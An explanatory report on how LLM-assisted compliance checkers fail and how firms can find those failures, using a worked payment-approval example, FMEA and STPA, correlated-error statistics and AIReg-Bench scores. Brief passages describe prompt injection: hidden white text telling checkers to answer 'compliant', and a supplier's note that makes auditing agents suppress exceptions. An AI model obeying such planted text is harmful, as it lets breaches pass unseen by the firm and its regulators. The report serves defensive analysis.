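# How failures of LLM-assisted compliance tools are found, detected and contained

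## What the tools do and how a wrong verdict takes effect

Compliance is the work an organisation does to follow the rules that apply to it and to be able to prove that it did. Some of these rules are laws, such as those against money laundering. Others are internal policies, such as a limit on what one manager may approve alone. Much of the daily work is checking. Someone takes a document, a transaction or the description of a system, looks up the rule that applies and decides whether the case satisfies it.

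Organisations now use large language models (LLMs) for parts of this checking. An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text that can read a document and write an answer about it. An LLM-assisted compliance tool is software that uses an LLM to help decide whether something obeys a rule. The tool's conclusion on one case, such as "compliant" or "non-compliant", is its verdict, and the reasons, quotations and citations it gives for that verdict are its justification.

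Cost is probably one reason for the interest in these tools. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, a set of test cases for such tools, cite estimates that a single assessment under the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI systems, can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, point out that many duties under the Act suit automation because they amount to processing information, such as compiling facts about a system's design and purpose or summarising its training data. They cite a forecast that automation will push the cost of compliance towards zero, but they also name duties it would not make cheaper, such as a required wait of several months before releasing a model.

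Together, research prototypes already cover reading, finding the relevant rule, giving a verdict and drafting the justification, though few do all four. Marino and colleagues describe one tool, by Makovec and colleagues (2024), that takes in datasets and project files, looks up the relevant parts of the AI Act and predicts how far the system complies. Another is a chatbot that helps users assess their own compliance. In the AIReg-Bench tests, the researchers gave each LLM the documentation and the article of the Act to apply, so it only had to return a score from 1 to 5 and a written justification.

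### One case from intake to action

Suppose a firm's policy requires two managers to approve any payment above €10,000 to a sales agent. Until January the threshold was €15,000. A request to pay an agent €12,000 comes in with only one manager's signature, which breaches the current policy.

The tool first turns the request into text and passes it to the model, along with any other records the firm has connected. Facts left out at this step cannot affect anything later. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) propose a fully automatic checker called the Inspector. They warn that it can pass a non-compliant system if the input lacks the facts that reveal the breach. They add that outdated input can cause it to pass non-compliant systems or fail compliant ones.

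Next the tool searches a store of rules for passages that seem relevant to the request and gives them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The results depend on what the store contains, so if the old policy is still there beside the new one, the search may return either. Some regulators now supply their rules in a form that software can read directly. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of UK financial firms, opened such an interface to its Handbook in August 2026. That should make it easier to keep the text current, but the tool must still choose the right rule for each case.

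The model then compares the request with the rule and generates a verdict, "non-compliant", and a justification that quotes the two-manager requirement and points to the single signature. Because both are generated text, a fluent justification does not guarantee that the verdict follows from the rule.

A reviewer in the compliance department reads the flagged request, agrees or disagrees with the flag, and gives sign-off, which is a named person's formal approval of a result before anyone uses it. In this firm, reviewers read every request the tool flags but don't read those it clears. Other firms may arrange this differently, but the tool saves labour largely because reviewers don't have to read every document.

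Consequential use is the point at which someone acts on a verdict, for instance by filing, paying, releasing or certifying. When the tool flags a request, a reviewer decides whether the firm sends it back for a second signature or overrides the tool and pays. A wrong flag causes some delay and takes some of the reviewer's time, but the reviewer can catch it before the firm acts on it. When the tool clears a request, the payments team releases the money without anyone reviewing the verdict, so a wrong clearance takes effect unchecked.

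Marino and Lane propose taking the person out of both paths. In their design, when the Inspector finds non-compliance, a second program, the Mechanic, alters the system under review and calls the Inspector again. This repeats until the Inspector finds compliance. The verdict therefore takes effect within the loop, and a wrong finding of compliance stops the repairs before the system complies.

People still seem to make most decisions at UK financial firms that use AI agents, which are software that carries out several steps by itself. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people make and execute. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. The figures cover every kind of business use, so they give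 only a rough idea of compliance departments. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), a law firm's summary of FCA guidance, explains that a firm stays responsible for its regulatory compliance when it relies on a vendor or a language model.

### How the workflow can fail

A failure mode is a specific way a step of the workflow can go wrong. The examples below all use the invented payment policy.

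| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False clear | The tool passes a real breach as compliant. | The tool clears the €12,000 request with one signature. |
| False alarm | The tool flags a compliant case as a breach. | The tool flags a €9,000 request for lacking a second signature that it does not need. |
| Invented or misquoted rule | The justification cites a rule that does not exist, or changes its wording. | The justification quotes a clause 7.6, and the policy ends at 7.5. |
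| Superseded rule | The tool applies a version that is no longer in force. | The tool applies the old €15,000 threshold. |
| Missed exception or second rule | The tool applies the main rule and overlooks another that changes the result. | The policy demands two signatures at any amount for government contracts, and the tool checks only the threshold. |
| Justification that does not support the verdict | The reasons do not lead to the conclusion. | The justification notes that a signature is missing, and the verdict is "compliant". |
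| Inconsistent verdicts | The same case receives different verdicts. | The tool flags the request on Monday and clears the identical file on Tuesday. |
| Obedience to hidden instructions | The model follows text that someone planted in the reviewed document. | White text on a white background tells automated checkers to answer "compliant". |
| Changed behaviour after a model update | Verdicts shift although the rule and the documents are the same. | After an update the tool starts to accept a typed name as a signature. |

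False clears and false alarms are the two kinds of wrong verdict. The other seven entries describe faults that may produce either kind, or neither. For example, a tool that uses the old threshold of €15,000 clears payments that now need a second signature. If the firm had raised its threshold in January instead of lowering it, the same stale document would have produced false alarms. A tool that invents a clause may still be right to flag the request, but the invention matters because the reviewer relies on the quotation and may repeat it to a manager or a regulator.

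*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 70% of the financial firms it surveyed named hallucinations (confident output that is false) and unreliable output among the main risks of AI. This figure measures concern rather than error rates, but invented legal authorities have reached the courts. An article on the legal news site Mondaq discusses a 2026 case in the Royal Court of Guernsey in which a man without a lawyer acknowledged using AI for his submissions, and the court warned about fabricated citations.

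Firms only partly control model updates because they often do not own the model. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 63% of financial firms run internal workflows on foundation models (large general-purpose models) from outside suppliers. Legal 500 notes that 81% of firms in the Bank of England and FCA survey relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms for their most important third-party systems. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that firms reported stronger controls before deployment than after, and that model updates now get more attention in contract negotiations. The Paypers reports that the FCA's examples of poor practice include firms that did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

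### Ten thousand documents a month

The invented firm checks 10,000 documents a month, and 200 of them are breaches. Its tool flags 180 of the 200 breaches and 490 of the 9,800 compliant documents.

| | Tool flags | Tool clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Compliant | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The tool is right on 180 + 9,310 = 9,490 documents, or 94.9%. A tool that cleared every document without reading it would be right on 98%. When breaches are rare, overall accuracy mostly measures how a tool treats compliant documents. It barely reflects the 20 breaches among the 9,330 cleared documents, about one in every 467.

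A further difficulty is that "false positive" is used for opposite errors. People who screen customers and payments usually mean a false alarm, as in the article on Mondaq, which presents fewer irrelevant hits as a hoped-for benefit of AI. Marino and Lane treat compliance as the positive result, so their "false positive" is a false clear. The choice also changes a tool's precision (the share of positive results that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the tool finds). The firm's tool has a precision of 99.8% and a recall of 95% if "compliant" is the positive result, but a precision of 27% and a recall of 90% if "breach" is.

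Marino and Lane regard false clears as especially serious because they leave violations in place and can lead to penalties and harm, so they call for high precision. That would not be enough in this example, where the tool's precision by their definition is 99.8% but it still clears one breach in ten. A buyer concerned about missed breaches should ask what share of them the tool misses.

The firm cannot answer that question from its own routine either. Each of the 490 false alarms goes to a reviewer, and the employee whose request is held up will probably complain. By the end of the month the firm knows that 180 of its 670 flags were real. It does not know about the 20 breaches the tool cleared, so it can calculate neither the 90% nor the 94.9%. Those who gain from a false clear, such as the sales agent who received the money, have little reason to report it. The breach may surface later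 through an inspection, a loss or an informant, or it may stay hidden.

Marino and Lane specify that their Inspector need not output anything when it finds compliance, which makes sense if the only purpose of the output is to guide repairs. But a reviewer who later wants to check a clearance has no justification to examine and must redo the whole assessment. A firm can avoid this by requiring a justification for every verdict, though it would then have to store about 9,000 more justifications a month.

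This difference in visibility can also lead a firm to adjust the tool in the wrong direction. Reviewers tired of false alarms might ask for a less sensitive setting. Suppose the new setting halves the false alarms to 245 but also catches fewer breaches. Reviewers now have 405 documents to check instead of 670, the share of flags that are real breaches rises from 27% to 40%, and overall accuracy rises to about 97%. Missed breaches double from 20 to 40, but the only sign of this the firm can see is a fall in confirmed breaches from 180 to 160, which it could easily attribute to a quieter month.

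### How widely organisations use such tools

*GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, in a study by the Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research, 86% of the financial institutions surveyed had adopted generative AI (which includes LLMs) for regulatory compliance or planned to do so. The main current uses are preventing financial crime, monitoring for regulatory purposes and keeping up with rule changes, according to HK01's Chinese-language news report *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*. Only some of that work involves giving a verdict on a case.

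Other surveys by official bodies and researchers are broader. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 86% of 196 UK firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024, though Legal 500 cautions that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two. The shift towards language models looks large. According to Lewis Silkin, generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported, whereas the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put foundation models at 17% of use cases. The two categories overlap but are not identical. Worldwide, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 71% of the financial firms it surveyed used generative AI, and that fraud detection was the most common risk and compliance application, at 57%.

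Companies that sell compliance products have asked more specific questions, but they have an interest in showing that adoption is under way. Hawk, which sells anti-money-laundering software, and the research firm Chartis surveyed 250 banks, payment providers and fintech firms, as CeFPro Connect reports. FinTech Global's *How banks are using AI in financial crime and compliance* gives the results for banks: 22% regularly used AI to monitor transactions for money laundering, and 16% to screen against sanctions lists. These modest numbers do not look inflated, since an earlier Bank of England survey, cited in Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector*, found that 20% of firms used AI against money laundering. But Chartis also reports that traditional machine learning and older language-processing methods are the most widely used, so much of the 22% may involve no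 LLM.

Wolters Kluwer, which also sells compliance software, found in its *Q1 2026 banking compliance AI trend report* (2026) that 31.8% of 148 financial institutions had AI or machine learning in production and 29.1% were running pilots. Moody's, which sells data and screening tools to compliance departments, put the use of AI in compliance at 53% in 2025, up from 30% in 2023. According to the Mondaq article that cites this figure, 84% of respondents in the same study saw significant strategic advantages in AI, but only 30% had seen it meet expectations in practice.

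The figures range from 16% to 86% mostly because the surveys differed in whether they counted plans or live systems, one task or a whole department, and any AI or only generative AI. None of the figures isolates tools in which an LLM gives the verdict, and nearly all of them cover only finance, though the Moody's study also covered professional services, government and the corporate sector. The surveys show that many financial firms already use AI somewhere in compliance and that generative AI is a growing part of that use. Nobody appears to have counted how many documents are cleared each month on an LLM's verdict alone.

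## Finding possible failures by analysis before testing

A firm can look for weaknesses in its workflow before the tool reads any documents. People who know the work go through each part of the workflow on paper and write down how it could produce a wrong verdict or let one take effect. They need no test data for this, and they can consider false clears that nobody would report. Engineers have two established methods for this analysis: failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which goes through a process step by step, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks at the decisions that control the process.

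### Failure mode and effects analysis

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a paper on the method in health care, describes the usual steps. An organisation picks a high-risk process, brings together a team from several disciplines and draws a flowchart. The team then lists how each step can fail, with the causes and effects. For the payment workflow, the team might consist of a reviewer, someone from payments, the policy owner and the engineer who connected the model.

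For each failure, the team also notes any existing check and rates severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. It might write these four entries (the ratings are invented).

| Step | Failure | Effect | Cause | Existing check | Severity × frequency × detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The record showing that a payment concerns a government contract is missing. | The tool clears a €6,000 request that needs a second signature. | The contracts sit in a system the tool cannot read. | None | 8 × 5 × 9 = 360 |
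| Finding the rule | The search returns the old €15,000 threshold. | The tool clears a €12,000 request with one signature. | Nobody deleted the old policy. | Yearly review of the rule store | 8 × 2 × 9 = 144 |
| Justification | The tool quotes a clause that does not exist. | The verdict is right, but the reviewer repeats the false quotation. | The model generates the quotation instead of copying it. | The reviewer may look it up. | 4 × 7 × 6 = 168 |
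| Review | The reviewer overrules a correct flag. | The firm pays without a second signature. | 73% of flags are false alarms, so the reviewer expects another. | None | 8 × 3 × 7 = 168 |

The last column shows the product of the ratings, called the "risk priority number", which can range from 1 to 1,000. The team starts with the highest. The missing contract record ranks first, which seems right because nothing in the workflow would catch it. But the invented clause, which leaves the verdict correct, ties with a reviewer who lets a real breach through and ranks above the old threshold, which leads to improper payments.

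In the Quality Digest column *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, Wheeler (2011) objects to multiplying the ratings. Multiplication needs a scale with equal steps and a true zero, such as weight or money, but these ratings only put failures in order. A team can agree that severity 8 is worse than severity 4 without any reason to think it is twice as bad, yet in the product, halving the severity cancels out doubling the frequency. Small differences of opinion also affect the ranking too much. If the team rates the frequency of the old threshold at 3 instead of 2, its number rises from 144 to 216, moving it from last place to second.

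The usual alternatives avoid multiplying the ratings. According to Sensemore's *fmea rpn calculator*, a vendor's guide, the joint handbook of the car industry bodies AIAG and VDA has users look up the three ratings together in a table, so that a low frequency cannot offset a high severity. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) ranks failures from the verbal scales without turning them into numbers.

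A firm can also let severity alone decide the response. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts four severity levels from a US military safety standard. At the "critical" level, which covers materially wrong results and missed findings, a person must review the result before anyone relies on it. Degraded but usable results get only periodic sampling. On that scale, every entry in the table except the invented clause would probably count as critical, however rare the team thinks it is.

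### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and builds on an accident model by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in this model, most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems start when parts that each work as designed interact badly.

The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as money paid to a sales agent against policy, and the hazards that lead to them, such as a payment sent before the required approval. Next they draw a diagram of who controls what. In the example, the policy owner controls the rule store, the tool decides where each request goes, and the reviewer can release a flagged payment. Then they look for circumstances that would make each of these control actions unsafe.

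*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four situations: the action does not happen, happens and causes a hazard, happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or not long enough. Duration would matter for a temporary freeze on an agent's payments, but it hardly applies to clearing a request. The last column of the table below therefore lists wrong information that could lead someone to take or withhold the action instead. Analysts normally look for such causes in the next step, when they write "loss scenarios".

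| Action | Unsafe if given | Unsafe if withheld | Unsafe if mistimed | Wrong information behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool clears a request. | A required signature is missing. | A proper payment stalls, and the firm breaks its contract with the agent. | The tool clears the request before the contract record arrives. | The old €15,000 threshold |
| The tool flags a request. | Flags on proper requests are so common that reviewers skim them. | A breach goes straight to payments. | The flag arrives after the daily payment run. | A misread amount |
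| The reviewer overrules a flag. | The breach is real. | A proper payment stays blocked. | The reviewer decides before the second manager has replied. | A justification citing an exception that the policy does not contain |
| The policy owner replaces the rule text. | The new file is only a draft. | The old threshold stays in use. | The new text goes in a week after it takes effect. | The owner's belief that a new upload deletes the old file |

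The analysts turn each entry into a requirement. For the late flag, the requirement might be that the payments team releases no payments until the tool has returned a result for every request in the run. An FMEA team could easily overlook the late flag because no single step failed. The tool flagged the right request, and the payment run started on schedule.

Such a thorough analysis takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 loss scenarios. Researchers have therefore started to use LLMs to list them. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) used a six-point version of the checklist on an LLM application and found LLMs effective at working through it. A firm that does this should probably use a different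 model from the one in its own tool, since whatever that model misses in a document it may also miss in the analysis.

### Why a second check can protect less than it seems

The "existing check" column of an FMEA tempts a team to count safeguards and assume that each removes its usual share of errors. Suppose the firm wants to catch the 20 breaches its tool misses each month and has a reviewer read every cleared request before payment. The number of breaches that still get through is:

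breaches × the tool's miss rate × the reviewer's miss rate on the breaches the tool missed

A reviewer who judges independently and misses 20% leaves 200 × 10% × 20% = 4 breaches. A reviewer swayed by the word "compliant" at the top of the file might miss 70% and leave 14. The firm pays for 9,330 extra readings a month in both cases, but it catches 16 breaches with the independent reviewer and only 6 with the swayed one. These miss rates are invented, but experiments on real reviewers have found that wrong machine advice lowers their accuracy.

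An ordinary test may not tell the two reviewers apart, because each could miss 40 of the 200 breaches, or 20%. The independent reviewer would miss 4 of the 20 breaches the tool cleared and 36 of the 180 it flagged, while the swayed reviewer would miss 14 and 26. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes separating them by dividing the checker's miss rate on errors the first party actually made by its miss rate on errors planted independently. A result of 1 indicates independence. The swayed reviewer scores 3.5, which is 70% divided by 20%.

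Even if the reviewer never sees the tool's verdict, more than 4 breaches will usually get past both, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 100 of the breaches are easy, with miss rates of 2% for the tool and 4% for the reviewer, and the other 100 are hard, with miss rates of 18% and 36%. The average miss rates are still 10% and 20%, but the expected number of breaches that get past both is 100 × 2% × 4% plus 100 × 18% × 36%, or about 6.6. Ghanem, following earlier work on software reliability, expresses the difference as a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here the escape rate is 3.28%, which is the 2% expected if misses were independent plus a covariance of 1.28 percentage points.

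The problem is worst when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it means that nobody can multiply the safeguards' error rates. The payment workflow has at least three such causes:

- **The same missing document.** If the contract record never reached the file, the reviewer who reads that file cannot see the breach either.
- **The same outdated rule text.** A reviewer who looks up the threshold in the tool's rule store, or trusts the quotation in the justification, also works with €15,000.
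- **The same model.** If the second check is another LLM from the same family, it may well misread the same sentence in the same way.

Adding checkers does not help catch failures that a shared cause hides from all of them. Suppose 12 of the 20 missed breaches were missed because of a missing record, and each reader independently misses 20% of the other 8. One reader leaves 13.6 breaches undetected on average, two leave about 12.3, and at least 12 remain however many readers check. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives the general formula. If a shared cause hides a fraction γ of the faults from everyone, and each of k checkers independently misses a fraction q of the rest, then γ + (1 − γ)q^k of the faults escape, and adding checkers shrinks only the second term.

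Using models from different companies reduces the overlap in their errors, but apparently by less than a buyer might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine LLMs from seven model families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In the main test, unanimous verdicts were wrong about 9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten LLM judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that neither model family nor prompt style simply explained the shared errors. Neither study tested compliance work, so the exact figures may not carry over, but compliance verdicts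 also depend on whether one text follows from another.

A second check can still help. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had AI agents write 48 programs to one specification and ran each on a million inputs. The programs often failed on the same inputs, in many cases where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues from theory that using a different model is only part of the remedy, because both models also need an outside reference to check against. In the payment example, a reviewer could open the contract system directly, and a short conventional program could compare the amount with the threshold and count signatures. That program would avoid the model's reading errors but would still fail if it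 took its threshold from the stale store.

A firm that wants to know how often its person and its tool are wrong together has to score both on the same cases. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals count these shared errors. In their hypothetical example, the clinician is wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%, so independent errors would coincide on 0.71%, but the audit finds both wrong on 1.5%. To their knowledge, nobody has published this count for a site's own cases. The audit would also need many cases. With a limit of 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors, a pair whose errors really are independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000.

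### What published analyses found

Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to an LLM-assisted tool they had built to draft safety analyses. They examined it as a system whose controllers included the model, the automatic validators and the engineer who can override them. The hazards they found would also concern a compliance department. The tool might fail to log a model call, attribute two results to different model versions, or email a report while validation errors are still open. Someone might also tamper with the input to steer the analysis. From these hazards they derived eight requirements, such as an audit log and a fixed model version.

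They then had LLMs run the analysis and searched the output for wording that matched the eight requirements. Two strong models together covered all eight, while a weaker pair covered only three. The strong pair also covered all eight for a code-review assistant that can block changes to software, even though the assistant's description never mentioned logging or fixed versions. These results suggest that the hazards are common to such tools and that the results of automated analysis depend heavily on the model used.

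Later tests confirmed only part of this work. On 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a separate set of 21 rules about the content of the analysis raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Adding the eight requirements made no measurable difference. Tetteh and colleagues expected this, since a single request does not test a log or a version record. That is a fair explanation, but the eight requirements are still supported only by argument, not by a measured reduction in failures.

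Ghanem and Al-Bander analysed an agent that is closer to the payment workflow. It matches purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags exceptions. In one version, internal audit checks it with a second agent from the same model family. An instruction to suppress an exception, hidden in a supplier's note, would then tend to work on both agents. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that this audit would catch and report only 5.9% of such faults. The figure follows from two rates that they assumed and did not measure: 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's, and the internal team reports 60% of what it finds.

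An experiment by Boston and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Reins AI, shows what an analysis done on paper can get wrong about a system. They ran an early LLM workflow for an accounting audit 220 times on synthetic documents, 100 of those runs with a planted error, and sorted the alerts from their monitors by severity. The workflow included a validator that was supposed to compare documents, but because of a wiring fault it received no other documents and returned "pass" every time. A team working from a flowchart would have listed this validator as an existing check. Another component read every document as if it were an invoice. These faults, which the researchers knew about beforehand, made the runs with planted errors indistinguishable from the clean ones.

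The severity ratings were also misleading. Of 243 alerts rated critical, 220 came from stray system files that the simulator had counted as documents. The researchers had assigned a critical rating in advance to the monitor that checks for a mismatch between expected and processed documents, which seems reasonable in theory.

### How often failures occur, and which ones the list leaves out

An analysis on paper cannot establish how often a failure occurs, so the frequency column contains guesses. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which presents a risk register for an AI research agent, rates one risk 2 out of 5 for likelihood because it is "possible in theory" and nobody has yet demonstrated it. For a new system, the lack of a demonstration may only mean nobody has looked for one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls its severity ratings illustrative and unvalidated.

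The team can also list only the failures it thinks of, and it may overlook many. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* reports that LLMs proposed 79 failure modes missing from experts' earlier analyses of a software tool for planning radiotherapy. Most concerned software and operations, but the three that scored as high-risk all involved unclear roles and accountability. The additions show that the earlier lists were incomplete, but the longer list may be too, and some of the 79 failures may never happen.

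Lists of faults found in real projects help analysts identify possible failures before testing. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) covers 13,602 closed issues and accepted code changes from 40 software projects and includes a manual analysis of 385 faults. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes 15 failure modes of LLM applications, including shifts between model versions. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) also classifies failures by where in the workflow they arose and whether the agent or the surrounding system was responsible, which makes it easier to match an entry to a step in an FMEA.

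A smaller list of failures comes from work closer to compliance. Paukstys (2026), in *A Multi-Analyst LLM Pipeline for Auditable Rule Discovery*, used four commercial LLMs to extract detection rules from the documentation of 68 medical data sets. The observed failures included invented citations, thresholds that drifted from sensible values, confused labels and changes between model versions. An automatic check flagged 51 threshold problems among 649 extracted rules. This is one company's account with a single human curator, but a compliance team could use its entries directly in an analysis, since a drifting threshold is the kind of error that would let the €12,000 payment through.

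Such lists still give no failure rates, because a project's issue tracker records the faults that someone noticed and reported but not the number of runs that went well. Silent errors, which usually include false clears, are probably under-represented. The lists also go out of date, as does a firm's own analysis. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for LLM applications, points out that suppliers change models and users change the stored documents after release, so the system that someone inspected may not be the one running a week later.

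A firm can replace some of the guesses with counts fairly easily. For the missing contract record, which the invented team gave a frequency of 5, it could take 100 past payments on government contracts and count how many reached the tool with the contract attached. It is harder to find out how often the model misjudges a complete file, because the firm first needs files whose correct verdict it knows.

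## Tests against expert judgement

Experts read a set of cases and record the right verdict for each, called the expert label. The tool then reads the same cases, and the testers compare its verdicts with the labels. A benchmark is a published set of labelled cases with a scoring method.

### How AIReg-Bench was built

Marino and colleagues built AIReg-Bench to test whether LLMs can judge compliance with the EU AI Act from technical documentation. Hardly any real documentation is public, and paying experts to write it would have cost too much, so they used gpt-4.1-mini. The model first described fictional AI systems for eight uses that the Act treats as high-risk, such as credit scoring, exam monitoring and emergency dispatch. It then described ways each system might break one of five articles, which cover risk management, data governance, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and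 security, and wrote excerpts of documentation to match. The researchers steered a third of the 120 excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

The labels came from six people with legal training: two qualified attorneys, three law graduates and a law student. Three of them read each excerpt and scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and the median of the three scores became the expert label. The instructions allowed about 20 minutes per excerpt.

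Ten LLMs then scored the same excerpts, with the text of the relevant article and nearly the same instructions as the experts. Unlike the experts, they could not look anything up. The table shows each model's agreement with the median expert, and how often its score was the same, higher (more compliant) or lower.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
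| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

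### What weighted kappa measures

Two people who hand out scores at random will still agree now and then. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The weighted version also counts how far apart the scores are. In AIReg-Bench the penalty is the square of the distance, so scores one point apart cost 1 and scores four points apart cost 16. Weighted kappa is then:

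1 − (total penalty ÷ total penalty expected by chance)

*Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), a study of chatbots for schools, used the same statistic because it counts a 3 against a 4 as a milder disagreement than a 1 against a 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.863 despite matching the expert label on only 60% of the 120 excerpts, because it was within one point on all but 7.

If a firm clears every case that scores 4 or 5, a tool that gives a case 4 instead of 3 clears a case that should have been flagged, yet under weighted kappa this counts as the mildest possible error. Marino and colleagues therefore also split the scores into 1–3 and 4–5 and calculated F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest F1, 0.913, but ranked seventh on kappa.

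Kappa also depends on how common breaches are in the test. The payment firm's tool agreed with the correct verdict on 94.9% of documents, but because nearly all documents are compliant, chance alone would give 91.6%, so its unweighted kappa is about 0.40. A tool that clears everything has a kappa of 0. If half the test documents were breaches, the payment firm's tool would have a kappa of 0.85 with the same rates of misses and false alarms. If one vendor reports 0.85 and another reports 0.40, the difference may therefore come from how common breaches were in their test sets.

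In extreme cases, kappa can be close to zero even when raters rarely disagree. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two clinicians checked labels that an LLM had given to health questions. They both found the label reasonable for 92–95% of the questions, but kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18 because they judged so few labels unreasonable.

### The direction of error

A compliance department needs to know whether a tool tends to score too high or too low, and kappa does not measure this. Grok 3 mini and o3 have almost the same kappa, but Grok 3 mini scored above the median expert on 42.5% of excerpts and below on 4.2%, while o3 scored above on 20.8% and below on 40.8%. With the same threshold for clearance, Grok 3 mini would tend towards false clears and o3 towards false alarms. The most lenient model was o3 mini, which scored above the median expert on 54.2% of excerpts and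 below on 1.7%. Some of these differences are harmless, since a score of 5 instead of 4 clears a case that the experts would have cleared anyway.

Marino and colleagues tested a stricter prompt on GPT-4o alone, replacing an instruction to be "rigorous but fair" with one to be critical and "harsh but fair". The average amount by which the model scored above the experts fell from 0.458 points to 0.125. However, agreement with the experts, measured by weighted kappa, also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, and the average distance from the expert label grew from 0.558 to 0.642. The harsh prompt lowered scores overall but did not make the model better at identifying the excerpts that deserved a low score. A firm that wants fewer false clears would have to test such a prompt on its own cases and count both false clears and false alarms.

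The researchers also ran GPT-4o without the text of the article. Its kappa dropped to 0.654, still well above chance, so agreement with experts does not by itself show that the model based its verdict on the rule.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Marino and colleagues describe the benchmark as a snapshot of September 2025. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with 2026 models, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a current product.

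### What "correct" means when experts disagree

The expert labels are uncertain. Marino and colleagues measured agreement among their experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two raters. Alpha was 0.651, which they call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. The experts disagreed most about an excerpt on a credit-scoring system, which two of them scored 5 and one scored 1. The median is 5, so a model that answered 1 would receive the largest possible penalty even though it agreed with one expert, who may have noticed something the other two overlooked.

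Some of the disagreement arose because some annotators scored more strictly than others. One tended to score about 0.9 points low and another 0.6 points high, and without these two, alpha would rise to 0.786. The researchers kept both annotators' scores, which seems right, because removing people who disagree makes the labels look more reliable without making them more accurate. The law is another source of disagreement, since courts have not yet interpreted the Act and its technical standards are unfinished.

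Experts agree more in some other fields. For *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark for decisions on insurance claims, two pairs of claims experts checked about a tenth of the cases. The pairs agreed on 91.5% and 91.3% of judgements, with kappas of 0.822 and 0.805. Insurers have settled claims for a long time, so they probably have firmer conventions than lawyers reading a new statute.

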